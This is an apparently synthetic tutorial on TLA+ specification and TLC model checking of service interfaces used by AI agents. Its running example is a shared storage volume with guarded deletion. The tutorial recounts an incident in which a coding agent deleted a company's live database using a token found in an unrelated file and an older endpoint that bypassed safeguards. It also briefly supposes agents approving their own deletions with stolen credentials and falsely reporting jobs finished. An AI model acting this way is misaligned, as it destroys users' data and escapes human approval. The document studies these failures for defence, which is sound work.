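# Formal specification and model checking of workflow interfaces used by AI agents

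## Workflow interfaces for agents and the sequences they must refuse

A workflow interface is the set of operations that outside programs use to move a process forward on a service, such as creating a storage volume, backing it up and deleting it. Some of these operations are safe only after others. A formal specification of the interface defines mathematically which operations the service allows in each situation. A model checker then checks every situation the specification can produce for violations of a stated rule. Railway engineers use roughly this method to check signalling, and cloud providers use it to check the protocols behind their storage systems. A newer use is checking services called by AI agents, often by several at once.

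### Agents and the calls they make

An agent is a program driven by a language model that chooses its own next step and acts by calling tools or web interfaces. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Inside Privacy summarises it, similarly defines agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to complete real-world tasks. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* contrasts chatbots, which only produce text, with agents, which can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. An agent's wrong guess can therefore turn into a wrong action.

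Many agents use outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose current text on tools is *Tools* (2026). The agent's client program requests a server's list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The language model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, and the server runs the tool and returns a result for the model to read. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call.

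If a request breaks a business rule (the standard's example is a departure date in the past), the server sends a written error message back along the same path. The client should pass this message to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. Because the agent receives the refusal as more input, it may well try something else, and the service must be ready to refuse that too.

Since July 2026 the protocol has kept no memory between calls. Each request stands alone and can go to any copy of the server, according to the release post for that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A service that needs to connect calls issues an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model sends it back with later calls. The basket's contents stay with the service. The service also has to record the order of events, such as whether a backup came before a deletion, because no single agent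 can know what the others have done in the meantime.

MCP servers can also label a tool as destructive, and a client may respond by asking the user to confirm. These labels are hints, and a server can mislabel its tools. A post on the labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) advises developers to keep actual safety guarantees in "deterministic controls". Each label also describes only one tool, so it can't express a rule about the order of several calls.

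### A deletion that came at the wrong moment

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test copy of the system when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file, but the volume belonged to the live system.

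The hosting company was Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab traced the loss to one authenticated request. Railway's API ran such deletions immediately and offered no undo, although its dashboard gave users 48 hours to cancel the same action. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

The request was well formed, the token was genuine, and deployment scripts routinely make such calls. But nobody had approved this deletion, and the interface did not check for approval or for a copy of the data. The token gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that a narrower one would have suited the work better. A narrower token would probably have prevented this loss, but it would not solve the general problem, because a token limits which volumes a caller may touch without requiring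 that anything happen first. An agent authorized to delete old volumes can still delete one a minute after another agent has written to it. The delay helps more, since a mistake can be reversed for two days if someone notices it, but after that the deletion is permanent.

### The running example

In one example, several agents share a storage volume. Any of them can write to it, take a snapshot of it (a copy of its contents at one moment) or ask the service to delete it. Each write produces a new version, which the service numbers. A human can approve deletion of a particular version. The service may delete the volume only if a snapshot holds its latest version and a human has approved deletion of that same version.

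Suppose the latest version is number 7. It is easy to refuse a delete request with no snapshot and no approval, as in the PocketOS case. A less obvious sequence is: snapshot version 7, approve deleting version 7, write version 8, delete. A service that checked only whether a snapshot and an approval existed would destroy version 8 without a snapshot of it. If an agent took a second snapshot after the write, no data would be lost, but the service must still refuse, because the human agreed to delete version 7 and may never have seen what version 8 added.

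The approval includes a version number because other agents keep writing while a human decides. Under MCP, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Minutes can pass between the request and the answer.

The example also assumes that the service can distinguish a human's approval from an agent's, which is not guaranteed. Railway's interface treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from a deployment script, because the token was the same. An agent that finds the approver's credentials can approve its own deletions, and rules about versions will not prevent this.

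### States, steps and guards

Leslie Lamport designed TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps in ordinary mathematics. His *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) treats an execution of a program as a sequence of states, each of which assigns a value to every program variable. For the volume, a state records whether the volume exists, the number of its latest version, which versions the snapshots hold and which versions a human has approved for deletion. A step leads from one state to the next. A write, for instance, changes the latest version from 7 to 8 and nothing else.

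A workflow state machine describes a process as a set of states and the steps allowed between them. What can happen next depends only on the current state, so the state must record any past event that matters. This is why the example stores the approved version instead of relying on an approval having happened at some point.

A guard is the condition that must hold for a step to be allowed. The guard on deletion requires that the volume exists, a snapshot holds the latest version, and a human has approved that version. If the guard fails, the service refuses the step and the state does not change.

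Even a correct guard can fail if the service evaluates it at one moment and acts on it at another. Imagine a service that handles agent A's request to delete in three steps: it reads the number of the latest version (A1), compares that number with the snapshots and approvals (A2) and erases the volume (A3). Agent B meanwhile opens the volume (B1), reads a file (B2) and writes a changed file back, which creates version 8 (B3). At the start, version 7 is the latest, with a snapshot and an approval. Each possible order of these six steps is an interleaving. Three of them come out like this:

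| Interleaving | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | The service deletes version 7, as it should, and B finds no volume to open |
| B1 B2 B3 A1 A2 A3 | The service reads version 8, finds no snapshot or approval for it, and refuses to delete |
| B1 B2 A1 A2 B3 A3 | The comparison succeeds for version 7, then B writes version 8, and the service erases it |

Making the deletion atomic, so that no other caller's step can interrupt it, fixes the third case. For example, the service could hold a lock on the volume from A1 to A3 and make every write wait for the same lock. B's write then happens either before the deletion starts, in which case the service refuses to delete the volume, or after it finishes, when the volume no longer exists.

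### Invariants, safety and liveness

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. The invariant that matters for the volume is that if the volume is gone, a snapshot holds the last version written to it and a human had approved deletion of that version. The state must therefore keep the version number after the volume is gone. The statement "a snapshot holds the latest version" is not an invariant, because each write makes it false until someone takes a new snapshot.

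A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and the most common kind is an invariant. Other safety properties concern two consecutive states. *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* gives the example of a plastic bag that must never go from full to recycled without first being emptied. For the volume, a similar property could require that the version number never decreases. If a system violates a safety property, it does so at a specific step, and the events up to that step are enough to prove the violation.

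Safety properties alone cannot distinguish a careful service from a useless one. A service that refuses every request never leaves its starting state, so the volume is still there, the invariant always holds, and the service meets every safety property in the example. Lamport makes the slightly weaker general claim that a program which does nothing satisfies "most" safety properties, because the starting state can already violate a requirement.

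The specification therefore also needs liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For the volume, the liveness property is that once writing has stopped and the latest version has both a snapshot and an approval, an agent that keeps requesting deletion eventually gets it. No finite sequence of events can show that this property is violated, because the deletion could still happen later. Lamport grants that this makes liveness worthless in theory, since "eventually" could mean a billion years. He argues that it is still useful in practice, because proving that a program eventually finishes is easier than proving that it meets a deadline, and a program that never finishes will miss any deadline.

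Liveness checks also catch mistakes in the description. Suppose its author means to write that the approved version must equal the latest one, but instead writes that it must be greater. Humans can approve only versions that exist, so the guard never holds and nobody ever deletes anything. Every safety check therefore passes, but the liveness check fails at once.

Liveness properties also need careful wording. If one agent writes every few seconds and the human needs a minute to decide, each approval is out of date by the time it arrives. Every refusal is correct, but the volume is never removed. The property above still holds, because it requires removal only if writing stops. An owner who wants the volume removed anyway would need a different workflow, perhaps one in which a request for approval freezes further writes.

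### Why tests miss faults of order

The number of interleavings is easy to work out. With n callers taking three steps each there are 3n steps, and 3n distinct items have (3n)! orders. But each caller's own steps must stay in sequence, and of the 3! = 6 ways to arrange them only one does that. Dividing by 6 once for each caller gives

(3n)! / (3!)^n

which is 20 for two callers, 1,680 for three, 369,600 for four and 168,168,000 for five. The same reasoning with two callers and two steps each gives 4!/(2!)^2 = 6, and *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* finds six paths when it draws out two counters that each count to two.

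The faulty service above loses data whenever B3 falls after A1 and before A3. B3 can come before A3 only if A3 is the last step of all, which leaves ten arrangements of the other five steps. In one of the ten, B finishes before A begins and the service correctly refuses. The other nine lose version 8, so nine of the 20 interleavings are bad, but the two that a programmer would naturally test, all of A and then all of B or the reverse, are both fine.

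Testing may not soon reveal the fault, even though nine of the 20 interleavings produce it, because the interleavings are far from equally likely. The service might get from A1 to A3 in a few milliseconds, while an agent can take seconds to compose its next call. A test that simply runs both callers together gets whichever order the timing produces, so it could pass thousands of times despite the fault. Lamport warns that a concurrent program that has worked correctly for years can start to fail often after a small change to the hardware, the operating system or even the other programs running beside it. Abdelwahab observes that agents move faster than human users and take more turns, which is likely to make such changes in timing more common.

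A more elaborate test rig could force each order in turn. At a thousand orders a second, it would need almost two days for five callers and more than four years for six. But many orders pass through the same states, so a search can cover the states without replaying each order.

### What a guarantee of refusal would cover

Can anyone show that the service refuses what it should in every order of events? If so, what would that show about the agents?

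The first question concerns only the service. The description can let any caller attempt any operation at any time, so nobody has to predict what a language model will do. Railway engineers ask the same question about an interlocking, the system that locks points and signals so that no signaller can authorise conflicting train movements. For the volume, a positive answer would mean that no sequence of calls to this interface destroys data that lacks a snapshot or an approval.

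The second question is harder, because the guarantee covers only the interface it describes. Railway's dashboard already had protections against hasty deletion, but by Abdelwahab's account the agent bypassed them through an older endpoint. A guarantee about the dashboard would have been true that day, and the volume would still have been deleted. Knowing that an interface refuses correctly is also not enough to predict what an agent will try next, or whether a team of agents that keeps being refused will ever finish its work.

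## Writing the workflow and its callers in TLA+

About forty lines of TLA+ can describe the volume, its snapshots, its approvals and the agents that call the service. In Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+*, every such description consists of an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps between states. The properties to check, such as the rule that deletion never loses data, are also TLA+ formulas.

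Lamport had the Temporal Logic of Actions, the logic underlying TLA+, by about 1990 and the full language by about 1995. *Formal specification and verification* (Merz, 2019) traces the design to his colleagues' failed attempt to specify a queue by listing the properties its users would observe, which led Lamport to conclude that it was better to describe the machine itself. PlusCal is a companion language that looks like program code, and a tool translates it into TLA+. P and Quint are separate languages for similar work. P describes a system as state machines that send each other messages, and Quint combines the logic of TLA+ with type checking and a syntax like that of a programming language.

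### Variables and the starting state

The specification uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `==` | is defined as |
| `=` | equals |
| `/\` and `\/` | and; or |
| `=>` | implies |
| `\A` and `\E` | for every; there exists |
| `\in` | is a member of |
| `x'` | the value of x in the next state |
| `[]` and `<>` | always; eventually |
| `<<x, y>>` | the tuple of x and y |

It begins with declarations and the initial condition:

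```
---------------- MODULE Volume ----------------
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Agents
VARIABLES status, ver, snap, appr, pc
vars == <<status, ver, snap, appr, pc>>

Init == /\ status = "live"
        /\ ver = 1
        /\ snap = 0
        /\ appr = 0
        /\ pc = [a \in Agents |-> "idle"]
```

`EXTENDS Naturals` imports arithmetic on whole numbers. `CONSTANT Agents` declares a set of agents without fixing its size, so the same specification works for two agents or twenty. The next line declares the five variables, and `vars` is shorthand for all five.

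`status` is either "live" or "deleted". `ver` is the number of the latest version of the data, `snap` is the version that the most recent snapshot captured, and `appr` is the version that a human most recently approved for deletion. The specification omits older snapshots and approvals because the guard on deletion concerns only the latest version. `Init` describes a new volume that is live and holds version 1. `snap` and `appr` start at 0 because nobody has yet taken a snapshot or approved a deletion.

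The variable `pc`, short for program counter, records how far the service has got with each agent's deletion request. Its value is a function, which a programmer would call a map or dictionary, and `pc[a]` is the entry for agent `a`. The last line of `Init` sets every agent's entry to "idle".

### The five actions

```
Write == /\ status = "live"
         /\ ver' = ver + 1
         /\ UNCHANGED <<status, snap, appr, pc>>

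Snapshot == /\ status = "live"
            /\ snap' = ver
            /\ UNCHANGED <<status, ver, appr, pc>>

Approve == /\ appr' = snap
           /\ UNCHANGED <<status, ver, snap, pc>>

Check(a) == /\ pc[a] = "idle"
            /\ status = "live"
            /\ appr = ver
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "checked"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<status, ver, snap, appr>>

Delete(a) == /\ pc[a] = "checked"
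             /\ status' = "deleted"
             /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "idle"]
             /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, appr>>
```

Each definition is an action, which is a formula about a pair of consecutive states. A step counts as a `Write` step if the `Write` formula is true of the states before and after it. The lines about only the state before the step are the guard. The lines with a prime and `UNCHANGED` describe the state after it.

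`Write` requires a live volume and raises the version number by one. `UNCHANGED` means each variable it lists keeps its value. Lamport reports that most programmers at first think such lines are unnecessary, because an assignment in a program leaves other variables unchanged. But a mathematical formula does not constrain variables it doesn't mention. Without the last line of `Write`, a step that raised `ver` from 7 to 8 and also changed `appr` to 8 would count as a write, and the model would contain approvals that no human gave.

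`Snapshot` also needs a live volume, and it copies the latest version number into `snap`. `Approve` copies `snap` into `appr`, so the human approves deletion of whatever the newest snapshot holds. This assumes that the human's screen is current. The model is accurate on this point only if the real service rejects the click when a new snapshot has arrived while the human was reading about the old one.

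`Check(a)` is the service's test of a deletion request from agent `a`. The three lines of its guard require that `a` has no deletion in progress, that the volume is live, and that the approved version is the latest one. If all three hold, the step changes the agent's entry in `pc` to "checked". The `EXCEPT` expression means the old function with only that entry changed. Lamport warns against the shortcut `pc'[a] = "checked"`, which sets the entry for `a` but lets every other agent's entry take any value.

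`Delete(a)` models the erasure. Its only guard is that agent `a` has passed the check. It sets `status` to "deleted" and returns the agent's entry to "idle".

`Write`, `Snapshot` and `Approve` have no parameter because their effect is the same whoever calls them. An agent can therefore also write while it has a deletion in progress, which is realistic because an agent can have several calls open at once.

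### Choosing the size of a step

The faulty service described earlier handled a deletion in three steps: it read the version number, compared it, and erased the volume. `Check` combines the first two steps, which hides little because a write between them does the same damage as a write just after them. Combining `Check` and `Delete` would model a service with atomic deletion, so any proof would be about that service rather than the one actually running.

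Lamport gives a small example of what a coarse step can hide. Several processes each add one to a shared counter that starts at zero. If each addition is a single step, ten processes always leave the counter at 10. If each process first reads the counter and then stores that value plus one, the final value can be anything from 1 to 10. It is 1 when all ten read the counter before any of them stores a result. Finer steps make the model larger and its correctness harder to explain, so Lamport treats the choice of step size as a compromise between including useful detail and keeping the model simple enough to use.

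### The whole system as one formula

```
Next == \/ Write
        \/ Snapshot
        \/ Approve
        \/ \E a \in Agents : Check(a) \/ Delete(a)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NoLoss == (status = "deleted") => (snap = ver)

TypeOK == /\ status \in {"live", "deleted"}
          /\ ver \in Nat
          /\ snap \in 0..ver
          /\ appr \in 0..snap
          /\ pc \in [Agents -> {"idle", "checked"}]
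===============================================
```

`Next` is the next-state relation. A step satisfies `Next` if it is a write, a snapshot, an approval, or a check or deletion for some agent.

`Spec` describes the complete system. `[Next]_vars` abbreviates `Next \/ (vars' = vars)`, which means that either a `Next` step occurs or all five variables keep their values. The box in front means "always". So an infinite sequence of states satisfies `Spec` exactly when the first state satisfies `Init` and each later state either follows from the previous one by a `Next` step or leaves the variables unchanged.

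A step that leaves the specification's variables unchanged is a stuttering step. Specifications allow these steps because a state covers the whole world, including things that a particular specification never mentions. Lamport's example is a clock that shows hours and minutes. If its specification required the minutes to change at every step, it would be false of a clock that also shows seconds, because most of that clock's steps leave the minutes unchanged. Similarly, while a language model spends ten seconds composing its next call, a great deal happens elsewhere without changing the volume. Stuttering steps also let the infinite sequence continue after the workflow has finished.

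The most important invariant here is `NoLoss`, which requires that if the volume is gone, the newest snapshot holds the last version written to it. `NoLoss` does not cover the human's consent, but a second invariant with `appr = ver` in place of `snap = ver` would.

`TypeOK` lists the values that each variable may take. TLA+ variables have no types, so a variable may hold any value unless a formula prevents it. If the author had misspelt the new status in `Delete` as "delete", `status` would never equal "deleted", so `NoLoss` would be vacuously true in every state and its check would pass. `TypeOK` would fail at the first deletion and reveal the mistake.

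The two middle lines of `TypeOK` also explain why `Check` never looks at `snap`. `Approve` only ever copies `snap`, and `Snapshot` only ever copies `ver`, which never goes down. The approved version therefore can't be newer than the captured one, and the captured one can't be newer than the latest:

appr ≤ snap ≤ ver

When `appr` equals `ver`, `snap` must equal both, so a snapshot holds the latest version when `Check` passes. That may not be true by the time of deletion, and this first version of the spec contains a fault that a model checker can find.

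### The agent as an unrestricted caller

The module contains no prompts, goals, probabilities or description of a language model. `Agents` is just a set of names. In any state, any agent may take any action whose guard holds, and the specification sets no priority among these actions. In effect, each agent may attempt any call at any time.

The specification needs no extra lines for calls that the service refuses. A refused call changes none of the five variables, so it is a stuttering step, which `Spec` allows at any point. The model therefore already covers an agent that sends a thousand deletion requests and has them all refused. Lamport similarly observes that when a program is waiting for a condition, testing the condition and finding it false is mathematically the same as not testing it.

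This way of modeling callers predates language models. Lamport describes a program's user as a process that chooses its input arbitrarily, and he recommends assuming as little as possible about the program's environment. An agent can be described the same way, since nobody can predict its choices.

`Spec` is true of a set of behaviours, each a complete sequence of states. Any actual team of agents can produce only some of these behaviours, so an invariant that holds in every behaviour in the set also holds for that team. It still holds if the owner replaces the model, or if hostile text on a web page takes control of an agent. It holds even if an agent obtains the approver's credentials, because `Approve` can also happen at any time. In that case the data would be safe in a snapshot, although no human had agreed to the deletion. The argument requires that agents reach the volume only through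 these five operations, which was not true of the older endpoint at Railway.

*AgentVerify* (2026) applies the same idea to the orchestration layer, the ordinary code around the language model that passes on its tool calls and returns the results. It represents this layer as a finite state machine and treats the model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside it. Where several edges leave one state, they stand for the different choices the model could make there. The framework's rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which is related to the logic in TLA+. One rule requires human approval immediately before any high-risk tool call, and another forbids sending an email after a deletion.

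Where the rules are placed affects who can rely on the result. Rules in the orchestration layer can cover everything one agent does across many services, but they bind only agents that run inside that layer. The volume's specification covers a single service but applies to agents whose code the service's owner has never seen. The experiments in *AgentVerify* also did not fully test its idea, because they checked recorded runs instead of every choice open to the model.

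Because the specification leaves out the language model, it cannot distinguish a sensible call from a foolish one that the rules permit. Suppose an agent misunderstands its task and overwrites the volume with zeros, which raises `ver` from 7 to 8. The agent takes a snapshot of version 8, a busy human approves the deletion, and the service deletes the volume. `NoLoss` holds throughout because the newest snapshot accurately records the zeros. An agent also breaks no rule if it deletes the wrong volume with a fresh snapshot and a valid approval.

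*AgentVerify* has the same limit. It maps each event to one of about 120 states, and its example reduces a call to a database-writing tool to a single state for "database write". One of its rules does concern content, forbidding deceptive replies to humans. But the formula only combines facts supplied to it, so another program or person has to judge which replies are deceptive, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than that judgement.

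*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a 2026 blog post, describes a version of the unrestricted caller in which the model may return any string at every step. According to the post, the checker may then find violations involving outputs that no real model would produce, and these are hard to distinguish from real design flaws. This is a serious problem for an interface that accepts free text. It matters much less for the volume, where a violation is a short series of writes, snapshots, approvals and deletions that a few busy agents could easily produce.

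The other difficulty is that agents may misunderstand each other's data. In the post's example, one agent extracts personal information and passes it to another that can write to a public channel. Each agent does what it is allowed to do, but the combination causes harm. A specification can forbid that combination only if its author anticipated it and included a state variable that marks data as personal.

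Lamport points out that TLA+ also cannot express a claim about frequency, such as "99% of all possible behaviours end correctly". An owner who wants to know how often agents attempt a dangerous deletion has to measure it.

### Liveness and the assumption of fairness

`Spec` describes which steps may happen but does not require any of them, so it allows the volume to sit untouched forever. *Weak and Strong Fairness* illustrates this with a clock that ticks from noon to two o'clock and is then thrown into a lake. Unless the specification rules this out, nobody can conclude that the clock will ever reach three. Lamport adds that engineers often write only this kind of specification, because it can still catch every case in which a system does something wrong, and such errors are more common and harder to find than failures to act.

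To show that deletion eventually happens, the author must add an assumption that some steps do occur. These definitions go before the module's closing line:

```
Fairness == /\ \A a \in Agents : WF_vars(Delete(a))
            /\ WF_vars(\E a \in Agents : Check(a))

LiveSpec == Spec /\ Fairness

Removed == <>[](appr = ver) => <>(status = "deleted")
```

`WF` stands for weak fairness. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives several equivalent definitions, one of which amounts to saying that if an action stays possible from some moment on, it eventually happens. The subscript `vars` means that the step must change something, so stuttering doesn't count. In the first line of `Fairness`, we therefore assume that the service finishes each deletion that has passed its check. In the second, we assume that if a check could pass at every moment from some point on, some agent eventually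 requests one.

`Removed` is the liveness property. `<>[]` means "eventually always", so the formula means that if the approved version eventually becomes and stays the latest version, the volume is eventually deleted. Any write would make `ver` greater than `appr`, so the condition can hold only if writing eventually stops.

`LiveSpec` implies `Removed` as long as there is at least one agent. Suppose the volume is still live at the moment after which `appr` always equals `ver`. If some agent has already passed its check, `Delete` is possible for that agent and stays possible until it happens, so by the first assumption it happens. If no agent has passed, every agent is idle, and `Check` is possible for all of them and stays possible. By the second assumption some agent then passes, and the deletion follows as before.

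Weak fairness is not enough if writing continues. If one agent writes every minute, and a human approves the snapshot of each new version only a few seconds before the next write, `Check` is possible for a few seconds in every minute but never stays possible. Weak fairness therefore does not guarantee that it ever happens. *Weak and Strong Fairness* describes a similar job that fails and retries forever, although success is possible at the start of every attempt. Strong fairness assumes that an action which keeps becoming possible eventually happens, even if it also keeps becoming impossible. For the volume, this would mean that some agent's request eventually arrives during one of those few seconds. This is a strong assumption, because agents can take several seconds to compose a call.

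A badly chosen assumption can also conceal a fault. Lamport requires that the system can still meet a fairness condition after any finite series of permitted steps. The assumption `[]<>(appr = ver)`, which means that approval catches up with the latest version infinitely often, can break this rule. After a deletion that lost the latest version, `snap` stays behind `ver` because nobody can snapshot a deleted volume, so `appr` can never catch up. Adding this assumption to `Spec` would exclude exactly the deletions that violate `NoLoss`, and the invariant would follow from the combined formula even if the service were faulty. Lamport proves that weak fairness of an action already in `Next` can't conceal a fault this way.

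The line of `Fairness` about `Check` is less believable than the other one. The other line concerns only the service, which needs no further calls from the agent after a passed check, and its engineers can make it resume unfinished deletions after a crash. The line about `Check` depends on how language models behave. An agent may reach its limit on steps or spending, take an early refusal as final and report the job finished, or switch to another task. The argument about sets doesn't help here, because everything that real agents do through the interface lies within `Spec` but may lie outside `LiveSpec`.

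An old problem in computing has a similar feature. In 1965 Edsger Dijkstra asked how several processes could take turns at something only one may use at a time, such as a printer. As Lamport recounts it, Dijkstra insisted that a process must be free never to ask for a turn. Lamport's fairness condition for such algorithms accordingly applies to a process only once it has asked. The same treatment suits agents. Without the line about `Check`, the owner loses `Removed` but can still prove a more modest property:

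```
Finishes == \A a \in Agents :
              (pc[a] = "checked") ~> (pc[a] = "idle")
```

The arrow `~>` means "leads to", so the property holds if, whenever an agent has passed the check, the service eventually completes that agent's deletion. *Weak and Strong Fairness* describes this arrangement as guaranteeing that a workflow finishes if it starts, but not that it starts. An owner who also needs `Removed` could have an ordinary scheduled program request the deletion every hour. The line about `Check` would then be an assumption about that program, which is much easier to defend.

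## How a model checker searches every order of events

The volume's specification allows a deletion that loses data. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, can find this fault by building the set of states the service can reach, visiting each state once and testing the invariants there. It doesn't need to run through the interleavings one at a time.

### The search

Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe the algorithm, and TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* lists the same main parts in the current code. TLC keeps a record of every state it has found and a queue of the states whose successors it has yet to work out. The search runs as follows:

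1. TLC computes every state that satisfies `Init`, tests the invariants in it, and adds it to the record and the queue.
2. It takes the state at the front of the queue and computes every state that one `Next` step can lead to.
3. It looks up each of these successors in the record. If the successor is new, TLC tests the invariants, records the state with a pointer to the one it came from, and puts it at the back of the queue.
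4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until an invariant fails or the queue is empty.

An empty queue means the invariants hold in every reachable state. Unless the user turns the check off, TLC also reports any deadlock, which is a state that no step leads out of. The volume never deadlocks in this sense, because `Approve` has no guard.

TLC records only a fingerprint of each state, a 64-bit number computed from its contents, because whole states would take up too much room. Two different states could share a fingerprint, in which case TLC would skip the second and might miss a fault that it leads to. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any clash among 60 million states, roughly the largest search that Yu and colleagues report, is about one in ten thousand.

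Suppose the set `Agents` contains A and B. The only starting state is a live volume at version 1, with no snapshot, no approval and both agents idle. `Write` leads to a state with version 2, and `Snapshot` leads to one in which `snap` is 1. `Approve` copies 0 over 0, which leaves the state unchanged, and neither agent can pass `Check`. TLC therefore adds two states to the queue. Those two lead to four more, and those four lead to another eight.

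One of the eight states can be reached in two ways. After the snapshot, a human can approve version 1 before an agent writes version 2, or the agent can write first and the human then approve the old snapshot. Both orders end with `ver` at 2 and `snap` and `appr` at 1. The second time TLC reaches this state, it finds the fingerprint already in the record, so it explores what follows only once.

### A violation in five steps

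New states join the back of the queue, so TLC handles every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on outwards. This is breadth-first search. Within four steps of the start there are 30 states, one of them the result of a correct deletion, and `NoLoss` holds in all 30. It fails at the fifth step. TLC follows the pointers back to the start and prints the counterexample:

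| Step | `status` | `ver` | `snap` | `appr` | `pc[A]` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | live | 1 | 0 | 0 | idle |
| `Snapshot` | live | 1 | 1 | 0 | idle |
| `Approve` | live | 1 | 1 | 1 | idle |
| `Check(A)` | live | 1 | 1 | 1 | checked |
| `Write`, by agent B | live | 2 | 1 | 1 | checked |
| `Delete(A)` | deleted | 2 | 1 | 1 | idle |

The specification doesn't record who writes, so calling the writer agent B is an interpretation. Agent A's request correctly passed the check because version 1 was then the latest, a snapshot held it, and a human had approved its deletion. B then wrote version 2, and the service erased a volume whose newest data existed nowhere else.

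No shorter sequence breaks the invariant, because a deletion requires a passed check, the check requires an approval, the approval requires a snapshot, and the loss requires a write after the check. When TLC runs a single worker thread, its breadth-first search always finds a shortest counterexample, which makes the fault easier to understand. With several threads, the trace is only approximately the shortest (Kuppe, 2018, *State Space Explosion*).

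A short trace can also take a long time to find. Kuppe (2023), in *TLA+*, describes a fault in a Microsoft system that could leave a group of servers with several leaders. Breadth-first search took two days on a powerful machine and produced a trace of 29 states. When TLC followed randomly chosen steps instead, it found the fault in about ten minutes, but the trace had 89 states. Random exploration is worth trying early, but it can't show that a fault is absent.

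By default, TLC stops at the first violation, so it may miss others. *AgentRFC* (2026), which checks protocols for communication between agents, therefore runs TLC separately for each of its 11 invariants and gets one counterexample per violated invariant.

Checking liveness needs a different search, because only an endless behaviour can violate it. In a finite model, an endless behaviour must eventually loop, so TLC looks for loops that satisfy the fairness assumptions but never reach the desired state. This search is slower, and in an example from Kuppe, periodic liveness checks added 40 minutes to a run of about two hours.

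### Making the check and the deletion one step

The repair replaces `Check` and `Delete` with a single action:

```
Delete(a) == /\ status = "live"
             /\ appr = ver
             /\ status' = "deleted"
             /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, appr, pc>>
```

`Next` then includes only `Delete(a)` for each agent. The comparison and the change of status are the same step, so no write can come between them. As before, `appr = ver` guarantees that a snapshot holds the latest version, and nobody can write or take another snapshot after the deletion, so `NoLoss` holds.

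The running service has to match this. It can't erase a large volume instantly, but the atomic step only has to compare the versions and mark the volume as deleted, which a database can do in one transaction. Each write must likewise check the status and store its data in one atomic step. Once the volume is marked, the service refuses every write, so the erasure itself can take an hour.

### State explosion and bounds

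TLC would never finish checking the repaired specification as it stands. Agents can keep writing, each write raises `ver`, and the number of states is therefore infinite. The user has to choose a finite model, which takes one extra definition in the module, `Bound == ver <= 3`, and a short configuration file:

```
CONSTANT Agents = {A, B}
INIT Init
NEXT Next
CONSTRAINT Bound
INVARIANTS TypeOK NoLoss
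```

TLC doesn't compute the successors of states that break the constraint. Within this bound, the repaired service has 22 states, and `NoLoss holds` in all of them. The count is the same for any number of agents, because the repaired service stores nothing about individual callers.

The faulty version does remember something about each caller, namely its entry in `pc`. If TLC carried on past the violation, it would find this many states within the same bound for n agents:

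9 + 10 × (2^(n+1) − 1)

The nine are states without an approval, in which no agent can have passed the check. With an approval, `ver`, `snap` and `appr` have ten combinations, and each agent may or may not have passed. Each combination therefore gives 2^n states for a live volume and 2^n − 1 for a deleted one, because at least the agent that deleted it is idle again. The total is 79 states for two agents, 159 for three and 20,971,519 for twenty.

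This rapid growth is called state explosion, and it is more severe in most models. In *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) model a group of computers that must detect when all of them have finished. Each computer is active or inactive and has zero to three messages waiting, so it has eight possible conditions. Four computers give 4,097 states, which is 8^4 plus one state in which the group has detected the end. Six give 262,145. For a lock used in the Linux kernel, Kuppe reports 7 states with one process, about 10,000 with two, 36 million with three and more than 12 billion with four. Checking four processes took days on a 32-core machine.

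TLC can still check models of useful size. Depot, which runs a registry for software images, wrote a TLA+ model of the clean-up process that deletes unused data while other programs upload new data. The model's most important invariant, that a committed image never loses its data, is close to `NoLoss`. TLC explored 14,290,224 states in about 21 minutes. In 1999, Yu and colleagues needed seven and a half hours to check a model with about 12 million states.

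A bound can hide a fault. If `Bound` were `ver <= 1`, TLC would stop exploring as soon as agent B wrote version 2, so it would never reach the deletion that follows and the faulty service would pass. Learn TLA+'s *Optimizing Model Checking* says that most faults appear in small models, and the volume's fault needs only two versions and one agent, but this generalization rests on experience rather than proof. *The TLA+ Toolbox* (2019) notes that users typically check many separate models of one specification to gain confidence. Covering any number of callers at once requires a proof with an inductive invariant.

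Merging steps is another way to shrink a model. In an example from Learn TLA+, three workers process seven numbers, and TLC generates 28.4 million states. When each worker takes a number and adds it to its total in one step instead of two, TLC generates only 2.4 million. The guide warns against merging steps blindly, for the same reason that this volume's first specification makes `Check` and `Delete` separate steps.

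### Interchangeable agents

A state where A has passed the check and B is idle differs only in its labels from one where B has passed and A is idle. Loncaric makes the same point with two states that become identical when Alice and Bob swap names. If the user declares the agents to be a symmetry set, TLC converts each state to one standard form and explores only that. In the smallest example, from Vanlightly's *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (2024), two counters that each run from 0 to 2 have nine combined states, but only six if it doesn't matter which counter is which.

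In the faulty volume, only the number of agents that have passed the check now matters, and not which ones. The count of states drops to 9 + 10 × (2n + 1):

| Agents | States without symmetry | States with symmetry | Ways to rename the agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79 | 59 | 2 |
| 3 | 159 | 79 | 6 |
| 9 | 10,239 | 199 | 362,880 |

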